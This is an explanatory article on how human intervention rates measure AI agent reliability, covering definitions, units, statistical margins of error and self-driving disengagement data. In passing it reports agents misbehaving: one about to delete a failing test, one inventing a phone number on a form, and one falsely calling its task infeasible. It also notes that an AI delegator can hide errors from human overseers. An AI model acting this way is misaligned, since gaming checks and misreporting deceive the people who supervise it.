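# Human intervention rates as a measure of agent reliability

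## What an intervention rate is and where the idea comes from

An intervention rate measures how often a person steps in while an AI agent is working. The measure became familiar through road tests of self-driving cars, and companies and researchers now apply it to robots and to software agents that write code, run experiments or fill in forms. Most of them treat fewer interventions in a given amount of work as a sign that they can rely on the agent more.

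Suppose a software company gives a coding agent twenty bug reports, and an engineer watches it work. Over eight hours the agent reads files, edits them and runs tests, and the engineer steps in four times. She stops the agent as it is about to delete a test that it cannot get to pass. On another bug, she tells it which of two databases the report refers to. On a third, she corrects its reading of the report, then twenty minutes later gives up and writes the fix herself. She does not step in on the other seventeen.

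An agent, in this sense, is an AI system that uses tools or controls a machine to pursue a goal over many steps. The engineer is its supervisor, who watches it and can stop, correct or replace it. An intervention is an act that changes, stops or takes over what the agent is doing. The intervention rate is the number of interventions divided by the exposure, which is the amount of work over which she counts them. Four interventions in 20 tasks is a rate of 0.2 per task, and four in eight hours is 0.5 per hour. The reciprocal of the hourly rate is the mean time between interventions, which is two hours. If the agent took 1,600 steps, she intervened once every 400 steps on average.

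*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, defines the intervention rate as how often a supervisor must step in, and gives manual approval, correction and rollback as examples. It offers two formulas. One averages over tasks, and the other divides total interventions by total steps. Lassiter and Bent (2026) repeat both formulas in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey they wrote because researchers do not agree on what an agent is. They quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model directs its own process and tool use. So two papers that each report a rate "for agents" may have measured quite different kinds of system.

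An intervention rate depends on which interventions are counted. In *MatHarness*, Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a single run of a research agent that they built at the company Prentis AI. The agent spent about two weeks on an open question about copper-zinc catalysts, from the first idea to a finished manuscript, and made 13,679 tool calls (a tool call is one use of a program, such as launching a simulation). The log shows 16 human interventions, or one per 855 calls and one per 21 hours of calendar time. Nine of the 16 approved a choice at a decision point or answered a request from the agent, two steered the goal, and one was the initial instruction, which most people would not call an intervention. Only four corrected the agent's technical work, and counting only those four gives about one per 3,400 calls. Fei and colleagues itemise all the interventions, so readers can choose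 which to count. They also point out that one run doesn't show how much the next would differ.

### Reliability, capability and safety

A reliable agent does its job acceptably each time, under stated conditions. Engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system will run for a given length of time without failing at its intended job, when used under specified conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this engineering definition as its point of comparison. One standard measure of reliability in this sense is the mean time between failures, and the mean time between interventions is clearly modelled on it.

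Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton doubt that the classical definition applies unchanged to AI agents. It requires a clear notion of failure, but an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, or produce work that looks fine but breaks an unwritten rule. It requires a known mix of demands, but an agent on the open web may meet almost anything. It also requires fixed operating conditions, but the software around an agent keeps changing. Counting interventions is a simple way to avoid the first problem, because the supervisor decides on the spot what is bad enough to act on, but it makes her judgement part of the measurement.

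Capability, unlike reliability, is what an agent can do at its best, and a very capable agent can still let its users down. Two agents can have the same accuracy, each succeeding on 60% of attempts, but differ in consistency. Agent A always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while Agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Rabanser and colleagues use a measure that distinguishes such agents. For each task, they take the share of successful runs, p, and compute (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Agent A scores 1 on this measure, and Agent B scores 0.04.

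An intervention rate is a poor way to compare these two agents. If the supervisor catches and repairs every failure, both need 0.4 interventions per task. But with agent A, she soon learns which tasks to keep for herself and hands over only the others, so the rate drops to zero although the agent has not changed. With agent B, she has to check everything for as long as she uses it.

This consistency score is one of twelve metrics in the Princeton paper, which groups them into consistency, robustness (whether the agent copes with a rephrased request or a broken tool), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety. Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks five times. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall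 reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on the others. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Two benchmarks are a narrow base for a claim about agents in general, and the choice of metrics is open to dispute, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be consistent, but they argue that reliability still needs separate attention because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder tasks as the models improve. That seems right for as long as agents fail at all. The distinction between reliability and accuracy matters less on easy work, where a capable agent may already be close to perfect.

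Researchers measuring capability may even welcome interventions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They intervened when something unrelated to the agent's ability blocked it, because they wanted to see the upper bound of what it could do. The app went live after ten days and five interventions. Apple's rules or a crash in the surrounding software caused four of these, and the fifth was needed because the agent lost track of login credentials it already had. The result shows that the task is possible but, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, gives little evidence of how often the agent would succeed on a typical attempt.

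Finally, safety is about how much harm failures cause. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks. One occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. A supervisor who logs one intervention per failure would record the same rate for both. Rabanser and colleagues instead multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity. They keep the result out of the overall reliability score because averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. It is a little odd, then, that *AI Agent Systems* and Lassiter and Bent both classify the human intervention rate as a safety measure, since a plain count gives a misplaced document the same weight as a permanent deletion.

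### Why people want the number

Much of the unreliability in everyday use never shows in the finished work. A person who reviews a coding assistant's output before it takes effect acts as what Rabanser and colleagues call a "reliability backstop", so a bad suggestion annoys her but goes no further. They credit this arrangement with the wide adoption of coding assistants that are far from dependable. An agent that succeeds on nine tasks in ten and fails unpredictably on the tenth can be a useful assistant but may be unacceptable when it runs unattended. If a person corrects the tenth task, the finished work shows ten good results. An intervention count records that correction, which is probably the best argument for keeping one.

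Interventions are also far more frequent than accidents, so the engineer can at least compare her four interventions with next week's count. She can learn almost nothing from a day without a disaster, because an agent that ruined a database once in every thousand tasks would get through twenty tasks cleanly 98% of the time. The problem is greater for rarer failures. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a figure that nobody could check by waiting for crashes.

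Comparing intervention rates helps with accidents only if agents that need less correcting also cause fewer disasters, which may not be true. In the App Store experiment, the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form. Nobody noticed until Kapoor and colleagues read the logs afterwards, so this error wasn't included in the count of five interventions, though it was arguably more worrying than the mislaid credentials.

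Convenience is another reason to count interventions, since anyone can do it without a grading scheme or an answer key. *AIPC* (2026), an engineering report on agents that prepare AI models to run on Qualcomm's hardware, records the number of manual interventions alongside running time and type of failure, as measures "closer to deployment practice". However, what is counted can differ from the stated definition. *AIPC* defines the measure as the number of points where a human correction is necessary, but it counts how often the agent reported success or failure and asked for confirmation, or asked for a decision. Fei and colleagues took more care. Their system allows people to act only through recorded messages, approvals and rejections, so nobody can fix a file without leaving a record.

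The number of interventions is also a rough guide to what an employer pays for people to supervise an agent. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a system in which an AI model checks research plans, sources and reports for safety and refers doubtful cases to a person. On a test set of 828 examples, it referred between 45 and 94 cases, depending on the model used. Reviewers needed about 53 seconds to judge a source and 57 seconds to judge a report, or roughly 40 to 90 minutes in total. Reviewing all 828 examples at that pace would take more than twelve hours. The reviewers disagreed with the model in only one or two cases per run, so they spent nearly all of their time confirming its judgments.

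A count of interventions is still only a rough measure of the time they take. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of the trouble people have with commercial agents, puts intervention frequency first among the things evaluators should measure, and also includes the time and effort users need to recover from an error. The engineer's one-line answer about the database and her decision to write a fix herself each count as one intervention, though the second may have taken her an hour.

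### From test cars to long-running agents

The public learned of the measure through tests of self-driving cars. From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies testing these cars on its roads to report disengagements, meaning each time the autonomous mode was switched off because the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. The reports gave the press and the companies a number to compare, whether or not it was a good measure.

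Intervention rates were less useful when software agents worked only in short bursts, because a user who reads every reply doesn't need statistics on how often she corrected one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, lasts around 45 seconds (a turn is one stretch of agent work between two human messages). But the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 between the autumn of 2025 and early January 2026, before falling back somewhat. Fei and colleagues left their agent to run for two weeks. Nobody watches every step over stretches like these, so it becomes useful to know how often a person has to come back.

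Anthropic reported that among its own staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may well have improved, but the staff's months of practice with it and changes to the product around the model could also have contributed.

A lower intervention rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has improved. In the safety-checking system in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, GPT-4o asked for human help less often than o4-mini did, but the paper leaves open whether GPT-4o judged better or was merely overconfident. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a rate for chemistry agents that divides the number of mandatory human checkpoints by the number of consequential decisions, in order to distinguish systems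 that claim the same level of autonomy. A designer could halve that rate by removing half the checkpoints, without changing the agent's abilities.

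## Which human actions count as an intervention

People can approve an agent's work at a checkpoint, answer its questions, interrupt it, take over from it, and undo or repair what it has done. Researchers disagree about which of these actions are interventions.

Suppose the engineer next asks the coding agent to add a page to an online shop where customers can download their invoices. The agent asks permission six times to install a package or change the database, and she approves each time. It stops twice to ask a question, once about which currency format she wants and once about whether cancelled orders need an invoice. She interrupts it once because it is editing the wrong page, and twice more because she has changed her mind, first about how many years of invoices to show and then about the file format. The next morning she finds that the new page rounds sales tax wrongly, and she fixes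 the code by hand.

Her log now has twelve entries. The actions recorded differ in who started them, whether the agent had made a mistake, and whether they came before, during or after the relevant work.

| Human action | In her log | Who starts it | Has the agent erred? | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a proposed action | 6 | The agent, or the product's settings | Not necessarily | Before |
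| Answers the agent's question | 2 | The agent | Not necessarily | Before |
| Interrupts to correct | 1 | The supervisor | Yes | During |
| Interrupts to change the goal | 2 | The supervisor | No | During |
| Takes over the work | 0 | Either | Often | During |
| Undoes or repairs the result | 1 | The supervisor | Usually | After |

### Who starts it, and why

An agent usually asks for approval because a developer decided that it should. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, such as deleting a file or sending an email, but generally not for reading files or searching the web. Cost, novelty and effects on other people are other reasons to ask. These criteria all concern the type of action, so an agent that works perfectly will still stop for approval six times if its job involves six database changes.

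Lassiter and Bent reproduce an autonomy scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in which this choice separates two levels. At the lower level, the system acts only if a person approves, while at the higher level it acts unless a person stops it. Moving the engineer's agent up a level would remove six entries from her log.

When a person starts the intervention, the agent may or may not be at fault. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues had 20 people each complete 20 tasks on websites with an agent's help and asked them why they stepped in. Often the agent had clicked the wrong thing or was stuck in a loop. Sometimes it had ignored a stated requirement, such as that shoes cost under $100. But participants also stepped in over preferences they had never mentioned. Some asked the agent to buy toothpaste and thought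 about the brand only when they saw what it was choosing. Others took control before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo.

The word "correction" is ambiguous because it does not always refer to fixing an agent's mistake. In *IHBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service voice agents, a correction is an interruption in which callers correct something they said earlier, for instance by asking the agent to use their work email address instead.

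### Published definitions

The definition in *AI Agent Systems* covers manual approval, correction and rollback. At least seven of the engineer's acts qualify, and eight if her repair is close enough to a rollback. The survey doesn't mention answers to questions or changes of goal. Its two formulas, for N tasks in which task i takes Tᵢ steps, are:

- interventions per task = (h₁ + … + h_N) / N
- interventions per step = (H₁ + … + H_N) / (T₁ + … + T_N)

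The survey doesn't define h or H. If h is the number of interventions in a task, the engineer's day with twenty bug reports scores 4/20, or 0.20. If h is 1 for any task with an intervention and 0 otherwise, the day scores 3/20, or 0.15, because two of her four interventions were on the same bug.

Counting approvals as interventions also conflicts with the survey's own advice. The survey recommends human confirmation for high-impact changes, but it lists the intervention rate as a safety measure next to the rate of policy violations. A company that followed the advice would raise its intervention rate. If readers assume that lower is safer, as it is for violations, the more careful product will look less safe. Lassiter and Bent repeat the formulas but describe the interventions as "manual approval, rollback, or another corrective measure". This wording treats approval as a kind of correction,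 though the engineer who clicked "yes" six times corrected nothing.

The rate for chemistry agents in *Molecular LLM Agents* counts only gates, the mandatory checkpoints that the ordinary workflow cannot continue without. The paper gives the example of AutoLabs, which writes laboratory protocols that a person must verify before the instruments run. The rate excludes monitoring, later inspection, emergency stops and constraints set at the start. In the engineer's log, the six approvals are gates, and so are the two answers if the agent had to wait for them, but her interruptions and her repair are not. These exclusions are reasonable because the formula is meant to measure how much the agent may decide by itself, which the paper treats separately from competence.

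Thomas Herrmann, who studies human-centred AI at Ruhr University Bochum, takes almost the opposite view in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026). He defines an intervention as an unplanned, temporary change to an automated process, after which the automation resumes. His main example is a self-parking car. The driver may pause it while small children walk past, or briefly take the wheel to keep it off the soil around a tree. Permanently switching off the system or changing its settings does not count as an intervention. Herrmann adds that users who have to step in routinely would do better to replace or reconfigure the system. When an AI makes decisions rather than steering a car, a person intervenes by rejecting or altering a decision. Reviewing the decision is a precondition for intervening, but is not itself an intervention.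 By this definition, none of the engineer's six approvals was an intervention, though a refusal would have been.

Guo and colleagues look at who is in control. They define an intervention as an unbroken run of steps taken by the human, and they compute three ratios from it:

- frequency = interventions / all steps
- intensity = human steps / agent steps
- handback rate = the share of interventions after which the agent acts again

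If the agent makes 40 clicks in a web task and the user makes 10 in two bursts, the second of which finishes the job, the frequency is 2/50 = 0.04 and the intensity is 10/40 = 0.25. The handback rate is 1/2, because the agent resumed work after only the first burst. Unlike a plain count, the handback rate distinguishes a brief nudge from giving up on the agent. Some participants rarely stepped in, but when they did, it was late in the task and they tended to finish it themselves. However, approving an action or typing an instruction doesn't count as a step, so these measures would leave out most of the engineer's log.

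Developers also object to an agent's work without interrupting it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let it finish and then pushed back in their next message with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. The intervention rate therefore rises from 4.5% to about 50% of turns if pushback counts too.

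### One log, four counts

The engineer's log gives four different totals under four definitions that are all easy to defend.

| What counts | Entries that qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Every human act | All | 12 |
| Human-initiated stops | 1 interruption to correct, 2 to change requirements | 3 |
| Responses to an agent error | 1 interruption to correct, 1 repair | 2 |
| Work done by the person | 1 repair | 1 |

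If the agent worked for three hours, the mean time between interventions is anywhere from 15 minutes to three hours.

If the engineer turns off the approval prompts, the count of every human act falls from 12 to 6, and the other three totals stay the same. If she leaves the prompts on but the agent makes no mistakes, her error responses fall from 2 to 0 and her own work from 1 to 0, but the count of every human act falls only from 12 to 10. Changing the settings therefore lowers the broadest count three times as much as eliminating the agent's mistakes does. If she had instead settled her requirements before she started, human-initiated stops would have fallen from 3 to 1 with the same agent.

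The measured intervention rate can vary widely depending on which actions count. *Atria Dawn* (2026) includes a study of how people and agents share work, in which participants recalled the most consequential difficulty in each task. In 76.0% of 588 tasks, the work moved forward through human intervention. Participants mostly added context or clarified requirements (35.2%), or diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7%). They edited part of the work themselves in only 3.2% of cases and took it over in 0.7%. Counting all human help therefore gives 76%, while counting only the work people did themselves gives about 4%. Neither figure is a rate of intervention over all the work, because participants described only one difficulty per task, from memory.

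### Hard cases

The engineer's instructions did not settle the currency format, so a careful human colleague would have asked about it too. If her answer counts against the agent, an agent that guesses will get a better score. Baumann and colleagues found that coding agents already rarely stop to ask for clarification, and they think that users make up for it by interrupting and pushing back. Agents also ask needless questions. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system that translates programs from C to Rust. During one translation, an agent reported that its objective was infeasible when it wasn't, and the user had to overrule it. The user was correcting an error, even though the agent had started the exchange. A fair test is whether the agent could have settled the question from what it already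 had, but somebody has to apply that test to each question.

When a user changes her goal, the agent can't be blamed for missing a requirement that did not exist. But it can be hard to tell whether a goal has changed, because users often find out what they want by watching the agent. The toothpaste buyer who objects to a brand has not exactly changed her mind, but she had not told the agent her preference either. Guo and colleagues class both the ignored $100 limit and the unmentioned brand as preference misalignment. A measure of reliability should separate them, most naturally by what the user had told the agent by then. Some doubt would remain, because a good assistant might have looked up which toothpaste she bought last time.

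#### When the supervisor is another AI

In Reboot, one agent does the translating while others test its code, track its progress and suggest next steps. When this isn't enough, the system pauses and asks for outside help. Wang and colleagues recorded 125 such requests. Another AI, the User Delegator, settled 96 of them, and they counted only the 29 that reached a person as interventions. They also left out four small recoveries.

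The count of 29 interventions is the right measure of the human time required. Each took roughly five minutes, for a total of about two and a half hours, while a single translation ran for between 28 and 90 hours. But the translating agent and its checkers still got stuck 125 times, and adding a delegator does not make them better at translating. The 29 applies to the whole system and the 125 to the system without its delegator, so either number can mislead readers who don't know which system it describes.

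The delegator raises a bigger problem for oversight because about three-quarters of the requests for help never reached a person. If the delegator handled one of them badly, the human intervention count would not show it. A company could cut its intervention rate to zero by replacing the human supervisor with an AI, without reducing the agent's mistakes. It makes sense to reserve "intervention" for acts by people and to publish the number of AI corrections alongside the intervention count.

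#### Late corrections and quiet help

The engineer's tax repair is in the log only because she wrote it down the next morning. A product that counts interventions during a session would miss it. Baumann and colleagues could see some of this later work because they linked each session to the code that the developer eventually saved. Developers deleted about 30% of the code that agents had written, which a count of interruptions would not include. A deletion doesn't prove that the code was wrong, since people also throw away experiments. Developers who let the agent write nearly everything kept more of its code, but Baumann and colleagues note that this may reflect better output or less scrutiny.

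Bugs can also surface months later, so a count of repairs needs a stated cut-off, such as a week. It also needs a rule for whether a repair counts when a person asks the AI to make it. In the study for *Atria Dawn*, 354 of 627 tasks needed substantive revision. The AI made the changes after human feedback in 75.4% of those tasks, and a person edited the work directly in 19.2%. Counting only manual repairs would therefore include only about a fifth of the revised tasks.

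People can also steer an agent without interrupting it. Herrmann describes a driver who stands between her self-parking car and a tree so that the car detects an obstacle and turns sooner. The car's log would record an obstacle but no intervention. A user can steer a coding agent by editing a file it is about to read, or by writing a longer brief at the start, which *Molecular LLM Agents* would treat as an initial constraint and not count. Companies that run driverless cars face a similar question about whether to count advice from remote staff who do not drive the car.

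Herrmann's taxonomy includes interventions that people make to learn something. For example, an AI warns a plant operator that a pump is about to fail. She has a spare ready, so she deliberately ignores the warning to see whether the prediction is right. She has rejected the AI's output without knowing that it is wrong, and may even expect it to be correct. A count of rejections would include this as a failure of the AI.

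### Choosing a definition

Of the four counts, the number of human responses to agent errors is the best for judging reliability. It leaves out approvals, changed goals and necessary questions, none of which shows that the agent did its job badly. It should include repairs made after the session. Like any simple count, it misses unnoticed errors and doesn't show how serious the others were.

An employer who wants to know how much staff time supervision takes needs to count every human act, including approvals, because each one takes somebody away from other work. Some acts take far longer than others, so Guo and colleagues' intensity ratio is closer to what this employer needs than a count, although it leaves out the time people spend reading and deciding.

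A low count is harder to interpret as a measure of oversight. Zero human-initiated stops may mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody was looking, or that nobody could step in. On a scale of user roles that Lassiter and Bent reproduce, the user of the most autonomous agents is an "observer", who can read the activity log but can't change what the agent does. Someone assessing oversight would want to know how many consequential decisions passed through a person, which the formula in *Molecular LLM Agents* measures, and how often that person refused. The engineer approved all six requests, which we would expect if they were all sensible, but also if she had stopped reading them.

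For this reason it helps to publish the entries and not only the total. Fei and colleagues did this for their catalyst agent, and Anthropic partly does it by separating the stops that Claude Code makes from those that its users make. A program can count approvals and interruptions in such a log, but it still takes judgement to say whether the agent had erred. Baumann and colleagues had language models label the developers' messages, after testing the models against labels from human experts. The experts' agreement with one another was moderate to high, depending on the task. A count of error responses therefore contains some labelling mistakes that a count of stops does not.

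## Units of exposure and margins of error

An intervention count means little without its exposure, since five interventions could come from ten tasks or from ten thousand. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that records of AI failures rarely include exposure, so readers can't calculate rates. They want operators to publish how many systems are running, and for how many task-hours or tool calls. Anyone using these figures would still have to choose a unit of exposure and estimate how much of the resulting rate is due to chance.

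### Choosing a unit

On her day with twenty bug reports, the engineer intervened four times, and the agent ran for eight hours and took 1,600 steps. Suppose the same bugs would have taken her 40 hours by hand. The table shows her intervention rate in five units, and how each rate changes if the agent makes the same mistakes but works differently.

| Interventions | As it happened | Agent works twice as fast | Agent takes twice as many, smaller steps | Five copies share the bugs |
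|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per task | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Per 100 steps | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Per hour of agent running time | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Per hour on the clock | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Per hour of equivalent human work | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Doubling the agent's speed doubles its hourly intervention rate, although the engineer makes the same number of corrections. Running five copies at once leaves the rate per hour of running time unchanged, because the copies still run for eight hours in total. But they finish in 96 minutes, so she has to step in every 24 minutes instead of every two hours. An employer planning her workload needs the rate per hour on the clock, while someone judging the agent needs the rate per hour of running time, so a published hourly rate should be labeled as one or the other. It should also exclude the time an agent spends waiting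 for an answer, because slow replies would otherwise lower the rate.

The rate per step depends on how the developer divides up the work. A rate per hour of equivalent human work, meaning work that would take a skilled person an hour, doesn't depend on that division or on the agent's speed. However, somebody has to estimate how long a person would take, which is hard for a two-week research project that nobody has done by hand. A rate per task is the simplest to understand but ignores the length of the tasks. The same limitation affects the figures that AI companies publish, which are often per session or per turn.

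The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. For example, agent A might do 100 tasks of ten steps each and need 20 interventions, each in a different task, while agent B does 100 tasks of a hundred steps each and needs 60 interventions spread over 40 tasks. A looks better per task because it needed help on 20% of its tasks, compared with 40% for B. But B needed only 0.006 interventions per step, compared with 0.02 for A. If B kept the same rate per step on ten-step tasks, it would need about 0.06 interventions per task, less than a third of A's rate. However, the steps in long tasks may be harder or easier than those in short ones, so a fair comparison requires running both agents on the same tasks.

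Rates per mile depend on where and how fast a car drives. Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, studied a small electric vehicle that delivered mail on the campus of the University of California, San Diego. It drove itself for an average of 380 metres, or 106 seconds, between interventions. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, put a self-driving van on public roads and report 0.127 disengagements per kilometre, or 4.76 per hour. In the same units, the mail vehicle had 2.6 interventions per kilometre and 34 per hour. The van's rate was about 21 times lower per kilometre but only seven times lower per hour, because it drove almost three times as fast. Neither ratio compares the software fairly, since the mail vehicle spent part of each trip among pedestrians.

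The exposure should include only the agent's own work. Paz and colleagues fitted a logger that recorded each time the driver took over and handed back, so they could leave out the distance she drove herself, which was only about 23 metres per intervention. But a person who takes over from a software agent may work for hours, and including those hours would credit the agent with work it didn't do.

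### The margin of error on a count

In another week, with the same van and similar traffic, Seegert and colleagues might easily have counted 25 disengagements or 36. The usual way to quantify this kind of luck is the Poisson model, which assumes that interventions happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the expected number of interventions is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is:

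- P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

In this model, the variance of a count equals its mean. A count of about 30 therefore typically differs from its expected value by about √30, or 5.5.

Seegert and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, drove their van on 26 rides over four days in September 2025. It ran an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a suburban route of up to 9.9 km with city streets, country roads and a stretch of highway. They counted a disengagement whenever a safety driver or remote operator made an unplanned takeover to change the van's steering or speed. They recorded 30 disengagements in 236 km and 378 minutes of autonomous driving.

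For 30 disengagements, the exact 95% interval for the expected count runs from 20.2 to 42.8. If the expected count were 20.2, the chance of seeing 30 or more would be 2.5%, and if it were 42.8, the chance of seeing 30 or fewer would be 2.5%. A spreadsheet can calculate both ends from the chi-squared distribution, as ½χ²(0.025; 2k) and ½χ²(0.975; 2k + 2), where k is the observed count. Dividing by 236 km gives 0.086 to 0.18 disengagements per kilometre, or one every 5.5 to 11.7 km. The hourly rate is between 3.2 and 6.8. Even with 30 events, the highest plausible rate is about twice the lowest.

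Smaller counts are much less informative. The engineer's four interventions in eight hours give an interval from 0.14 to 1.3 per hour. If she counts eight in the same amount of work next week, she has no good reason to think the agent has got worse. Even if the agent hadn't changed, twelve interventions would be split between the two weeks at least as unevenly as four and eight about 39% of the time by chance.

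The reversal between agents A and B, however, is not due to chance, because their 95% intervals don't overlap in either unit. The intervals are 13–29% of tasks for A and 30–50% for B, and 0.012–0.031 interventions per step for A and 0.0046–0.0077 for B. More data would make both rankings more certain but wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

### When nothing goes wrong

Sometimes an agent gets through a whole trial without an intervention. The estimated rate is then zero, but the true rate almost certainly isn't. Suppose the agent has completed 200 tasks. If the chance of an intervention is p per task, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^200. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

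- (1 − p)^200 = 0.05
- 200 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/200 = 1.5%

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. In general, the upper bound after n tasks without an intervention is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A single intervention in the 200 tasks would raise the bound to about 2.4%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 tasks in a row without an intervention.

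Serious harms are much rarer than that. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

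A car twice as safe as human drivers would still have a 78% chance of failing this test by having at least one death within 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore also considered fleets that do have fatal accidents. To estimate a rate to within a fraction δ of its true value, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about (1.96/δ)² events. For a margin of 20% this is 96 events, which at the human fatality rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The van would reach 96 disengagements after about 750 km. The number of events needed doesn't depend on how good the system is, so if the van's disengagement rate halved, testers would have to drive twice as far to measure it with the same relative precision.

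Showing that a car is safer than human drivers is harder still. If its true fatality rate were 20% lower, Kalra and Paddock find that the fleet would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing this with 95% confidence. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years of driving. If the car were 5% safer, the fleet would need 215 billion miles.

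All these figures are correct given the formulas and inputs, but two assumptions make the required mileage too low. Kalra and Paddock treat deaths as independent events, although one crash can kill several people. They also treat the human death rate as a known constant, while acknowledging that it fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Their pessimism applies mainly to deaths. Reported crashes are so much more common that 1.6 million miles without one, about a month's driving for the fleet, would show that a car crashes no more often than people do.

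### What breaks the model

#### Interventions that come in groups

Interventions on the same task often have a common cause. Suppose a supervisor makes 20 interventions in 100 tasks. If they are independent, the exact interval is 0.12 to 0.31 per task. But if the agent got stuck on five tasks and needed four corrections on each, there are only five independent events, and the interval is about 0.06 to 0.47. The interval would also widen if parallel copies of an agent all misread the same instruction.

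Pan and colleagues recommend checking whether counts vary more than the Poisson model predicts and, if so, widening the interval. If the variance is φ times the mean, the interval should be about √φ times as wide. Another common method is to resample whole tasks at random many times and see how much the rate changes. Resampling whole tasks keeps each task's interventions together.

The van's disengagements clustered by place and cause but not by ride. Six of the 26 rides had none and no ride had more than three, so the variance between rides was at most about 1.0, slightly below the mean of 1.15. Six disengagements happened on the last part of the route, where the van stopped behind parked vehicles and could not work out whether to drive round them. Since all 26 rides used the same route in the same week, the interval shows only how much the count might vary on that route. The count could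 differ in a suburb with more or fewer cars parked in the lane.

Seegert and colleagues also judged, from the recorded data, that six other disengagements were unnecessary because the van was driving safely and legally. Excluding these and the six deadlocks leaves 18 disengagements, or 0.076 per kilometre, which is below the lower end of the original interval. Choices about what to count and where to drive can therefore change the rate by more than the chance variation that the interval measures.

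#### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Suppose an agent averages 0.05 interventions per easy task and 0.5 per hard one. In a month with 80 easy and 20 hard tasks, its overall rate is 0.14 interventions per task. If half the next month's tasks are hard, the rate nearly doubles to 0.275 without any change in the agent. The mail vehicle in San Diego drove 414 metres between interventions in the summer of 2019 but only 283 in the autumn, a drop Paz and colleagues attributed to students returning to campus.

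One recommendation is to report a separate intervention rate for each type of road. About 22% of the route to one college ran along alleys and pedestrian paths without marked lanes, compared with 58% of the route to another, so an average over both routes depends on how often the vehicle drove each one. One path had bollards that left 11 cm on either side of the vehicle, and the driver often had to take over there. For software agents, the equivalent is to report rates by type and length of task, then compare agents on a fixed mix of tasks. Each category then has fewer interventions, so its rate has a wider confidence interval.

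#### Changing versions

Pan and colleagues write that evidence about an agent "expires when the model, corpus, or tool chain changes" (a corpus is the set of documents a system searches). Strictly speaking, a new prompt also makes the agent a different system. A year of data on a coding agent could therefore cover a dozen systems, and the average intervention rate may not describe any of them.

A more flexible model allows the rate to change over time. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, applied one to disengagements from four companies in California, whose rates ranged from 0.08 to 0.59 per thousand miles. The expected number of events for vehicle i on day t is:

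- λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the vehicle drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the fleet's underlying rate, which falls if the software improves. Hong and colleagues fitted three standard curves from software engineering, then a more flexible one to check whether the standard curves were too rigid. They also allowed some vehicles to have persistently higher rates than others, a difference statisticians call frailty. Because the companies reported only monthly mileage, the researchers assumed each vehicle drove the same distance every day of the month. A smooth curve suits gradual improvement better than the sudden jump that can follow a new release.

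#### What an intervention does to the rest of the task

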